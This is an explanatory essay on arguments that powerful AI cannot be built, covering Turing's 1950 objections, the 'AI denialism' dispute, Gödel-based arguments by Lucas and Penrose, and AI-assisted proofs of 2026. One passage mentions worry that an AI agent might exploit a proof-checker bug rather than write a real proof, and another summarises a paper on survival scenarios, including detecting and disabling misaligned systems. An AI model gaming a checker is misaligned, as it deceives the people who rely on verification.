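# Arguments that powerful AI cannot be built, and the case for low-tech backup

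## What is being denied, and how to test the denial

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have given reasons why such machines must always fall short of human beings. Some hold that the human mind has a property no machine can have, a view called human exceptionalism. Others think software is too unwieldy for building machines that match people. Both groups deny that anyone can build powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious. Much of the debate uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, although definitions vary and some authors give none.

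### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that powerful AI "won't happen" may mean that no machine could ever be that capable, that current methods will not produce it, or that it will take a long time. Only the first is an impossibility argument. A person can doubt current methods, or expect a fifty-year wait, and still be sure that powerful AI will come.

The survey figure that sceptics quote most often is about methods. It comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 and surveyed the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Scaling up means building the same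 kinds of system with more data and computing power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also objecting to scaling alone when he ruled out human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Large language models (LLMs) are the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

Other answers in the survey also concern how to build powerful AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, more than 60% of respondents believed that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half "symbolic", meaning that it would use explicit rules and representations as well as learned patterns. The panel's chapter on embodied AI, which puts intelligence into robots, argues that a system that only reads text or watches video cannot learn to act for itself in the world. But within a page it adds that there seem so far to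 be "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents with human-level performance or beyond (AAAI, 2025). The respondents were mostly academics (67%) and mostly North American (53%), and they were judging the "current approaches" of 2024 and early 2025, so the 76% figure is dated even as a judgment of methods.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which included a question closer to whether AGI is possible. It analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and only about 5% of the 99,516 people invited completed it. Respondents could also disagree that AGI is inevitable without thinking it impossible, since a ban, a war or a lack of money could stop a project that would otherwise have succeeded.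 But anyone who thinks AGI impossible should have disagreed, so the 24% is a rough upper limit on how common that belief was in the sample.

Claims about timing are different again, because dates and test scores can count against them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, predicts that AGI will neither exist nor be imminent on that day. Part of its evidence was that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. That evidence would no longer hold if a newer model solved the puzzles, but the prediction would stay open until 2030. Such scores need not matter to someone who believes that no machine can ever think.

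### What a machine can compute

Several impossibility arguments depend on what computers can and cannot calculate, and they use the same few terms. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite set of exact steps that can be carried out mechanically, without insight. Mathematicians used the idea without a precise definition until the 1930s, when the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied one by describing an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, each holding a symbol or a blank, and a head that looks at one square at a time. A finite table of rules uses the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state to determine which symbol the head writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state the machine enters next. Any ordinary computer program can be rewritten as such a table, given enough tape.

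The Church-Turing thesis, in the common wording given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that every effective computation can be carried out by a Turing machine. A computation is "effective" if its method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. So a Turing machine could work out anything that a clerk with pencil, paper and unlimited patience could work out by following rules. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because effective computation is an informal notion, but every serious attempt to define rule-following has led to the same class of computations.

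The Church-Turing thesis covers methods that someone could follow by rule. Whether thinking is such a method is a separate question, so an argument that powerful AI is possible needs support beyond the thesis. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls it the Church-Turing fallacy to conclude from the thesis that computers can do whatever minds do. Specialists make this mistake too. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes opening a new encyclopedia and finding a perfect example in an entry under their own name.

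### The default argument for possibility

The usual argument that human-level AI can be built has two steps. First, the brain is made of ordinary matter, obeys the same laws as everything else, and produces intelligence, so no law of nature forbids matter from doing intellectual work at the human level. Second, evolution produced the brain without a designer, so it would be odd if deliberate engineering could never produce anything equivalent.

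People who argue that powerful AI cannot be built deny different things. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will deny that the brain alone produces intelligence. A materialist may accept that it does but argue that the brain's physics cannot be computed or, like Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, that nobody could ever obtain the mathematical model needed to reproduce the brain's intelligence.

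The other step, that a machine can do a brain's work without copying a brain, makes that resistance harder. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Mounk recalls the May 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had expected the computer to take a tactical advantage that he sensed would weaken its position later. It did not take it, and so found by sheer calculation the move that a grandmaster would have found by feel. Mounk argues that if a machine finishes in moments a task that used to take skilled people weeks, the world changes regardless of how the machine did it.

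A second route to good chess moves doesn't guarantee a second route to good law or good biology. The default argument also includes no claims about dates or designs, so it is compatible with the doubts of the AAAI respondents. But it shifts the burden of proof to critics. To show that powerful AI cannot exist, they have to find something that brains have and machines must lack, and then show that no other way of doing the work can succeed without it.

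### Turing's catalogue of 1950

Most of the candidates for that missing something are old. Turing (1950) collected them in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He then addressed nine objections, several of which people continued to raise long afterward.

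The theological objection holds that "thinking is a function of man's immortal soul," and that God has given souls to men and women but to nothing else, so nothing else thinks. Turing disliked the premises but answered in theological terms. He wrote that the objection limits God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant with a suitably improved brain and, by the same reasoning, to a machine. People who built such a machine, he argued, would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do when they have children.

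Turing called the next objection "heads in the sand": a world with thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so one hopes they are impossible. He thought that few people would say this so openly, but that it influenced most people who considered the matter, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking highly and like to base human superiority on it. He did not try to refute the objection and offered consolation instead.

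The mathematical objection is more substantial. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing himself had shown that every digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. According to the objection, human minds may have no such limits. Turing replied that people had asserted this "without any sort of proof", that humans often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine is not the same as outwitting all of them.

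Turing took the argument from consciousness from a 1949 lecture by a Professor Jefferson, who said that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on a strict reading, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the difficulty by a polite convention that everyone does. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine's performance as an easy contrivance if the machine could defend its choice of words under questioning as a good student would. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could play the imitation game.

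The "various disabilities" objection is a list of things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, do something really new. Turing thought that people had unconsciously generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were all specialised and clumsy and had very little memory, and had taken those features to be permanent. Ada Lovelace made a related objection in 1842, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that the evidence available to her concerned the machines of her day, and that machines surprised him all the time. *Notes on Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists the three remaining headings as continuity in the nervous system, the informality of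 behaviour and extra-sensory perception.

The argument that machines can never do certain things has weakened, since few people now doubt that a machine can use words properly. Turing noticed why the objection that machines lack souls would not weaken in the same way. He wrote that people who held the mathematical objection would mostly accept his game as a basis for discussion, while those who relied on souls or on dread of thinking machines would probably not be interested in any criteria.

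### The quarrel over "denialism"

Late in 2025, Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, revived Turing's diagnosis of dread under a harsher name in *The rise of AI denialism*, an essay in the online magazine Big Think. He argued that AI was improving at a stunning pace, but that the public preferred to hear that progress had stalled, that the output was "slop" and that the boom was a bubble. He attributed this to grief. People feared losing what he called cognitive supremacy and had entered the first stage, denial, which would leave them less prepared for the risks. In a companion essay for VentureBeat, he added that denialists often think creativity and emotional intelligence will always be beyond AI. Some critics defend the point about creativity by arguing that it requires an inner motivation. Rosenberg found this circular, because it defines creativity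 by how it feels to humans rather than by how original or useful the output is.

Mounk uses the same word for three claims common in the press: that AI is incompetent, that it is a mere "stochastic parrot" stringing words together by probability, and that its economic effects are overblown. He is right that AI was already not generally incompetent when he wrote. But none of these claims implies that powerful AI cannot be built. A journalist could believe all three about the chatbots of 2025 and still expect powerful AI in 2040.

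The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that made the parrot phrase famous, rejects the label in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026). She complains that it casts critics as frightened or ill-informed people who have opted out of the conversation. She says they reject its premises, including that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity, and would rather discuss labour, data and the companies' power. When the business professor Ethan Mollick invited critics to try the hardest possible tests of what AI can do, she answered "No, thank you" because she does not want to do the companies' testing for them. That is a fair decision about her own work, but it means her objections are mostly about who gains and who suffers, and a person could share all of them and still think powerful AI is feasible.

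Richard Stevens, a lawyer and technology writer, made a more formal complaint in January 2026. His Mind Matters article *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* defines denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts and contrasts it with denial, a common reaction to unwelcome news. Stevens argues that Rosenberg confuses the two and so treats disagreement as a symptom, a fallacy logicians call poisoning the well. He allows that some claims would count as denialism, such as the claim that AI systems never improve. Stevens is right about the logic, because a motive for believing something is not evidence that it is false. His publisher also has a stake in the matter, since Mind Matters belongs to a centre of the Discovery Institute and professes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", but rejecting his point for that reason would be the same fallacy.

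### What hangs on the answer

If powerful AI were harmless, the dispute would be mainly of philosophical interest. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument whose two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four main ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"); humanity bans the research that would produce such AI; extremely powerful systems arrive, but their goals do not lead them to destroy us; or people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do so.

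Each story works as a layer of protection, and disaster requires all four to fail. If p1 to p4 are the chances that each layer holds, given that the ones before it have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three layers has an even chance of holding. The risk is then about 11% for someone who gives technical plateau a 10% chance, and about 1% for someone who gives it 90%. If an impossibility argument were sound, p1 would be 1 and the risk would be zero, whether or not the other layers held.

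Cappelen and colleagues observe that surviving through a technical plateau "requires very little of us", whereas bans, alignment and monitoring all take work. People who wrongly expect a plateau therefore have a reason to neglect the other options. O'Donovan and colleagues found a slight sign of this connection. Of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

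Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the barrier exists. In response to the idea that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale, they cite Nick Bostrom's example of a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. AI systems might also improve their own successors. The danger does not depend on superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be enough. Some object that scaling language models will not produce planning, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that this objection concerns the next few decades, while their question covers a few thousand years. The failure of one method would only delay powerful AI, and only the impossibility claim would supply a permanent barrier, so that claim deserves careful examination.

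### Three questions for every argument

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody published on 1 April, offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. Each imitates a familiar argument about intelligence. Readers know the conclusion is false because they have seen larger machines, such as cranes. This makes the parody useful for examining the original arguments, since readers can concentrate on finding the error in the reasoning.

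One test is whether the missing property is needed for power. In the parody's "hard problem of largeness", machines can have physical size but not the deeper kind people mean when they call someone "larger than life", so no machine will ever *truly* be large. Even if that were so, a crane could still crush someone. Arguments from consciousness, understanding or the soul have the same problem. Even if machines lack the property, the critic has to show that some piece of intellectual work requires it.

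We can test a denial by applying its standard to humans. Garfinkel and colleagues also argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because height, weight and volume are different measures and nobody has said which one counts. By that standard, no human is larger than any other, as a footnote in the parody hints. They also claim that humans have "universal largeness" because they can always climb on one another's shoulders, but machines can be stacked too. Turing applied the same test in 1950, when he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the logical limits that apply to machines.

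One way to test a claim that powerful AI cannot be built is to ask what observation would count against it. Another of the seven arguments is that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. This is true, but it would still be true if someone built a machine the size of the Moon, so it tells us nothing about what can be built. A claim that no possible result could count against is usually no longer about whether powerful AI can be built. No experiment can refute a theorem, but an experiment can refute the assumption that ties the theorem to actual minds or machines. The test is also awkward for people who believe powerful AI is possible, because one powerful machine would refute the claim that it is impossible, but no number of failures would refute the claim that somebody will eventually succeed.

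The parody also argues from psychology that large machines are impossible, because fear of them is a relic of ancestral fear of large rivals. Rosenberg's appeal to grief uses the same reasoning in the opposite direction and is no better.

Garfinkel and colleagues explain in a footnote that they target the claim that supersized machines are impossible, not the milder claim that they are unlikely soon, because many of the people who worry about such machines already accept the milder claim and think it worth preparing for distant or improbable dangers anyway. Their joke exposes bad forms of inference, but it can't refute an argument against AI that relies on a premise about minds with no counterpart for size. Their seventh proof, for example, jumbles quantum mechanics with Gödel's theorem and breaks off where the details become "too dense". The serious version of the argument it mocks relies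 on the premise that human mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can reach.

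## Lucas, Penrose and Marks: the claim that minds do what no algorithm can

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, and the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose later strengthened the argument. The American engineer Robert Marks claims more broadly that creativity, understanding and experience are not algorithmic.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets one derive any statement.

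By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for every consistent formal system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a sentence about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence.

He began by giving every formula and every proof in F a code number. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, so that "the formula with number n has a proof in F" is an ordinary, though very long, arithmetical statement about n. The next step produces self-reference. Take the formula with number n, which contains a blank x, and put the number n itself into the blank. Let diag(n) be the code number of the resulting sentence. Now consider this formula:

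"The sentence with number diag(x) has no proof in F."

It has a code number too, say m. Putting m into the blank gives a sentence, G:

"The sentence with number diag(m) has no proof in F."

But diag(m) is by definition the number of the sentence produced by putting m into formula m, and that sentence is G. So G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is mechanical, so F could also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. F cannot disprove G either, unless it proves falsehoods about numbers. In 1936 the logician Barkley Rosser found a slightly more complicated sentence that removes this exception.

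The reasoning in the last paragraph from consistency to G can be written as arithmetic, and F can carry it out. F therefore proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which it cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that a machine has a finite number of parts, and so a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Someone with enough paper could write the operations down as rules and the assumptions as axioms, and everything the machine did would then correspond to a proof. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are therefore the theorems of some formal system F. This still holds if the machine includes a randomising device, as long as the device selects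 only among legitimate steps.

If F is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence G that the machine cannot prove. Lucas argued that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. He concluded that the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms creates a new system with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a routine that generates Gödel sentences and adopts them one after another has the same result, because the routine is still a finite rule. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names one definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

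Turing had replied to this kind of argument that people make mistakes too, and that outwitting one machine is not outwitting all of them. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. A model of the mind must be a particular machine, Lucas argued, so it is enough to beat whichever one the mechanist names. He admitted that the question that stumps the machine is "niggling". He also accepted that engineers might build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece.

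These admissions leave plenty of room for powerful AI. A machine that equalled skilled people at law, biology and engineering would still change the world, even if it could not establish the truth of its own Gödel sentence and so was not a complete model of the mind. Lucas's argument is about the nature of minds and, even if sound, does not rule out such a machine.

Turing had suggested that machines might change in kind once they became complex enough. Lucas conceded in reply that a very complicated artefact might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". No engineering success could refute him, because any artefact that coped with its Gödel question would by definition not count as a machine. His thesis therefore restricts what we may call a machine more than what anyone can build. Current AI systems, however surprising,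 are still machines in his sense because they run on digital computers that follow fixed rules at each step.

### Who knows that F is consistent?

Lucas's argument goes wrong in claiming that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F itself can prove this conditional. To assert G outright, the person must also know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for ordinary arithmetic, but a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995) observes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that there is no reason to think people can determine the consistency of any system they are given. If human reasoning really were such a system, people would be able to prove the conditional but not the system's consistency, which is the position they are in now.

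Lucas had anticipated this difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem would not apply. Lucas replied that people are fallible, not inconsistent. An inconsistent system will prove anything, whereas people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw a claim. When naive set theory, the natural way of reasoning about collections, turned out to be contradictory, mathematicians abandoned it and rebuilt set theory. Lucas added that Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system. He argued that a mind can use informal arguments from outside the system, and that it must assume its own consistency to think at all.

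This is a reasonable defence of trust in human reasoning, and Chalmers is willing to accept that people are basically sound. But it does not let anyone tell whether a particular program with billions of parts is consistent, which Lucas must be able to do to win his game.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so it is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves, but nobody would infer from this that their minds work on different principles from his.

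Mathematicians faced the consistency problem in practice in 2026. Many of them now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's rules make up a formal system, so Lean cannot establish its own consistency. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner responded with a checker and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. But that guarantee holds only "relative to set theory", according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so anyone who doubts set theory has to look for support in another system.

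People do step outside a system to vouch for it, as Lucas said, but at some point they rely on experience and trust instead of proof. A machine can also step outside a system. In his first attempt, Breitner worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude to write a program that justified each of Lean's moves within a separate system of set theory. He abandoned it because it was too slow, not because an AI couldn't understand the task.

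### Penrose's stronger version

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is more careful than Lucas's paper. It argues first that mathematicians do not discover truths by an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers agrees with this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that people run on a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot recognise.

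Penrose thought this hardly credible. He argued that the algorithm would amount to a set of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would surely recognise the ones they rely on as valid. Chalmers answered that a program simulating a brain would take in a statement, run for a long time and output "yes" or "no", and would not be written as axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

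Penrose (1996) conceded that such an algorithm was logically possible but thought its existence far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and nothing in our ancestors' lives would have selected for that. He thought it more likely that evolution had favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he took to be non-computational. This leaves out a third possibility, a general capacity for learning that is itself computational. Such a capacity would not need set theory built in, because it could be learned.

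Penrose's book also contains what philosophers now call his new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof that humans could in principle follow. For short, "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added.
3. A sound system is consistent, so on the same supposition the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
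4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from "I am F" by human reasoning, and F′ should contain everything that human reasoning can derive from "I am F". This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

If the brain does something no computer can do, some physical process in it must be impossible to compute. Penrose proposed that this process is a gravitational effect that makes quantum states collapse. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside nerve cells.

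Chalmers found the new argument free of the obvious flaws in the older ones, but he came to think that its contradiction comes from assuming that reasoners can be certain of their own soundness, and that it arises whether or not they are computers. To show this, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb, following a suggestion from Daryl McCullough. He considered a reasoner that can do arithmetic and make simple inferences, knows this about itself, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel's diagonal trick yields a sentence K that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe K. The reasoner can then argue, "If I believed K, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not, since that follows from K. My beliefs would then be inconsistent, but I know that they are consistent. So I do not believe K, which means that K is true." The reasoner now believes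 K, which contradicts its conclusion that it does not.

This derivation doesn't require the reasoner to be a computer. A mind with uncomputable physics in its neurons would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. So the contradiction in Penrose's last step gives no special reason to reject the supposition "I am F".

Penrose replied that Chalmers's paradox depends on letting the reasoner make claims about anything it likes. He proposed restricting the reasoner to what he called P-sentences, each of which states that a particular Turing machine computation never halts. A reasoner that announces only true P-sentences can safely trust its own announcements, because K is not a P-sentence and so is never among them. Penrose also thought that giving up on soundness would be too great a loss, since mathematicians trust their methods of proof and most of science depends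 on mathematics.

The restriction avoids Chalmers's paradox in the case Penrose describes. It is much less clear that the new argument still works, because its steps require more than P-sentences. They use the statement "I am F" and involve claims about which human methods of proof lead to truth.

Peter Koellner, a philosopher and logician at Harvard, examined the question formally in two 2018 papers. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* defines the claim that the mind cannot be mechanized as the claim that the mathematical outputs of an idealized human mind do not match those of any idealized finite machine. Gödel had concluded from his theorems only that either the mind cannot be mechanized in this sense or there are mathematical truths that even an idealized human could never prove. Lucas and Penrose claimed that the theorems establish the first alternative.

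Koellner's sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), shows that Penrose's new argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to sentences about truth and provability. Without restrictions, such notions produce paradoxes like the liar's "this sentence is false". Koellner therefore constructed a system called DTK, which handles both notions consistently. Gödel's two-part conclusion can be proved in DTK, but Penrose's further step to the first alternative fails. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, the philosopher Johannes Stern found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. Stern constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but judged the resulting argument intuitively implausible.

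Even a successful proof that minds can do what no algorithm can would apply only to an idealized mathematician with unlimited time and memory. Human mathematicians will only ever write down a finite amount of text, and for any finite text there is a program that prints it. Penrose accepted that real mathematicians fall short of this ideal, but asked how they could even strive towards it if they were mere computers. He said they can usually recognise and correct their errors against a standard that does not depend on any one person. A possible answer is that a proof checker, which is a simple program, can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, even though no program can decide every mathematical question.

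### Marks and the Lovelace test

Marks, a professor at Baylor University and the founding director of the Discovery Institute centre that publishes Mind Matters, set out the broader claim in *Non-Computable You* (2022). He argues that computers can only carry out algorithms and that some human abilities are not algorithmic, so no computer will ever have them. The argument is valid, and there are tasks that no algorithm can perform. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt. But nobody has shown that humans can solve it either, so Marks needs some other reason to think that the abilities on his list are not algorithmic.

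Marks's list includes understanding and conscious experience, such as the taste of a lemon. John Searle's arguments concern whether machines can have those. Creativity is easier to examine because Marks relies on a published test for it.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the test in 2001 and named it after Ada Lovelace, because of her remark that Babbage's engine could originate nothing. They thought that Turing's imitation game rewarded programmers for tricking the judges. The Lovelace test looks instead at the relation between an artificial agent A, something it outputs, o, and its human designer H. A passes if and only if three conditions hold:

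1. A outputs o.
2. The output is not the result of a fluke hardware error but of processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone who knows what H knows and has H's resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

Marks usually puts it more briefly, asking for results that go beyond what the programmer intended or can explain. He does not think a surprising result is enough. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished expert commentators, and Marks responded that the program had done what its makers built it to do, which was play Go.

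### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claim about creativity, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts can tell whether its ideas are new. During 2026, AI systems went from solving one fairly well-known problem to solving some of the most famous ones.

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results at once, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In text messages that her husband quotes in a blog post (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*), she wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise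 test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. She described this one as "some alien craziness" built by a strange recursive construction, different from the long code and the short code that researchers in her field favoured. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, thought that many of its citations were irrelevant, and still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

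The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles, and they ran the exported proof through several independently written checkers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no paper accompanied the code because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

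The two cases differ in how much credit the machine deserves. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A sceptic could reasonably say that much of the creative direction was his, but that is harder to say of OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

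The Fermat result is a different kind of achievement. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the central ideas already existed. Translating a proof of that length into code demands great accuracy and a good grasp of the material, but it is weak evidence about creativity.

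The Unique Games proof is a clearer case for the Lovelace test. Let A be OpenAI's model, H its designers and o the new code central to the proof. The model produced o, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because a hardware fault does not produce an argument that passes a formal check, and the same methods yielded hundreds of other results. Whether the model passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation under the third condition.

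If H must explain why the model arrived at this construction and not another, the model passes, because nobody can trace an idea like that through the billions of numbers inside a neural network. If a general account is enough, H can say that the designers chose an architecture, trained it on certain data, and could in principle repeat every arithmetical step. The model then fails, but so does every program that anyone will ever write, because a computer's steps can always be replayed. The test would simply assume that machines cannot be creative. A person would fail it too if scientists could describe their brain in the same detail.

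Marks's appeal to the programmer's intent has a similar problem. OpenAI meant its models to prove theorems, but universities also train mathematicians to do that, and nobody thinks less of a mathematician's new idea because of it. And since the third condition depends on what the designers can explain, it measures their knowledge more than the machine's creativity. If researchers got better at tracing how neural networks work, a proof that had counted as creative could stop counting as creative, even though the proof itself hadn't changed.

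A better approach is to judge the mathematics as people judge a colleague's work, by whether it is new and good. Moshkovitz knew the existing constructions as well as almost anyone and did not recognise this one. Another result in the same release solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. Quanta Magazine reports that AI discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted could not exist. A system that only repackaged the literature would probably have repeated the mistake.

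The Riemann proof also bears on this. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Although mathematicians have yet to work out how much of the proof is new in that sense, the claim that machines cannot do creative mathematics is no longer tenable. Someone can still insist that real creativity requires inner experience, but that version of the claim no longer gives any reason to expect that a machine will fail to prove a particular theorem.

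None of this refutes the strict Gödel claim, which never implied that a machine would fail at such problems. The claim concerns sentences that a given system cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean's system. In principle, a computer could have found that proof by checking every possible proof in order of length, although this would have taken longer than the age of the universe. Lean still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. An AI model can write that sentence down and prove it in a stronger system, but it has to trust the stronger system, just as a human would.

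Penrose's wider view has fared less well. He thought Gödel sentences revealed a non-computational understanding that mathematicians use throughout their work, and he argued that training a computer from the bottom up would not produce a substitute. The Riemann hypothesis is a fair test of that claim because it is equivalent to a P-sentence, a statement that a particular program never halts. For 167 years mathematicians could not prove that the program runs forever, until one working with Claude, a trained neural network, did. Penrose could answer that Claude succeeded without understanding anything, but then the work did not require the machine to understand.

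## Searle: the claim that machines have no understanding and no motives

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued in 1980 that running a program would not by itself give a computer a mind, however well the computer performed. If a machine can prove theorems without understanding them, for example, its good performance does not prove that it understands. Searle did not predict that computers would perform badly. In 2014 he added that machines without minds have no motives, and that people therefore need not fear that machines will turn on them.

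### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear the story will say he did not eat the hamburger, although they were never told this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

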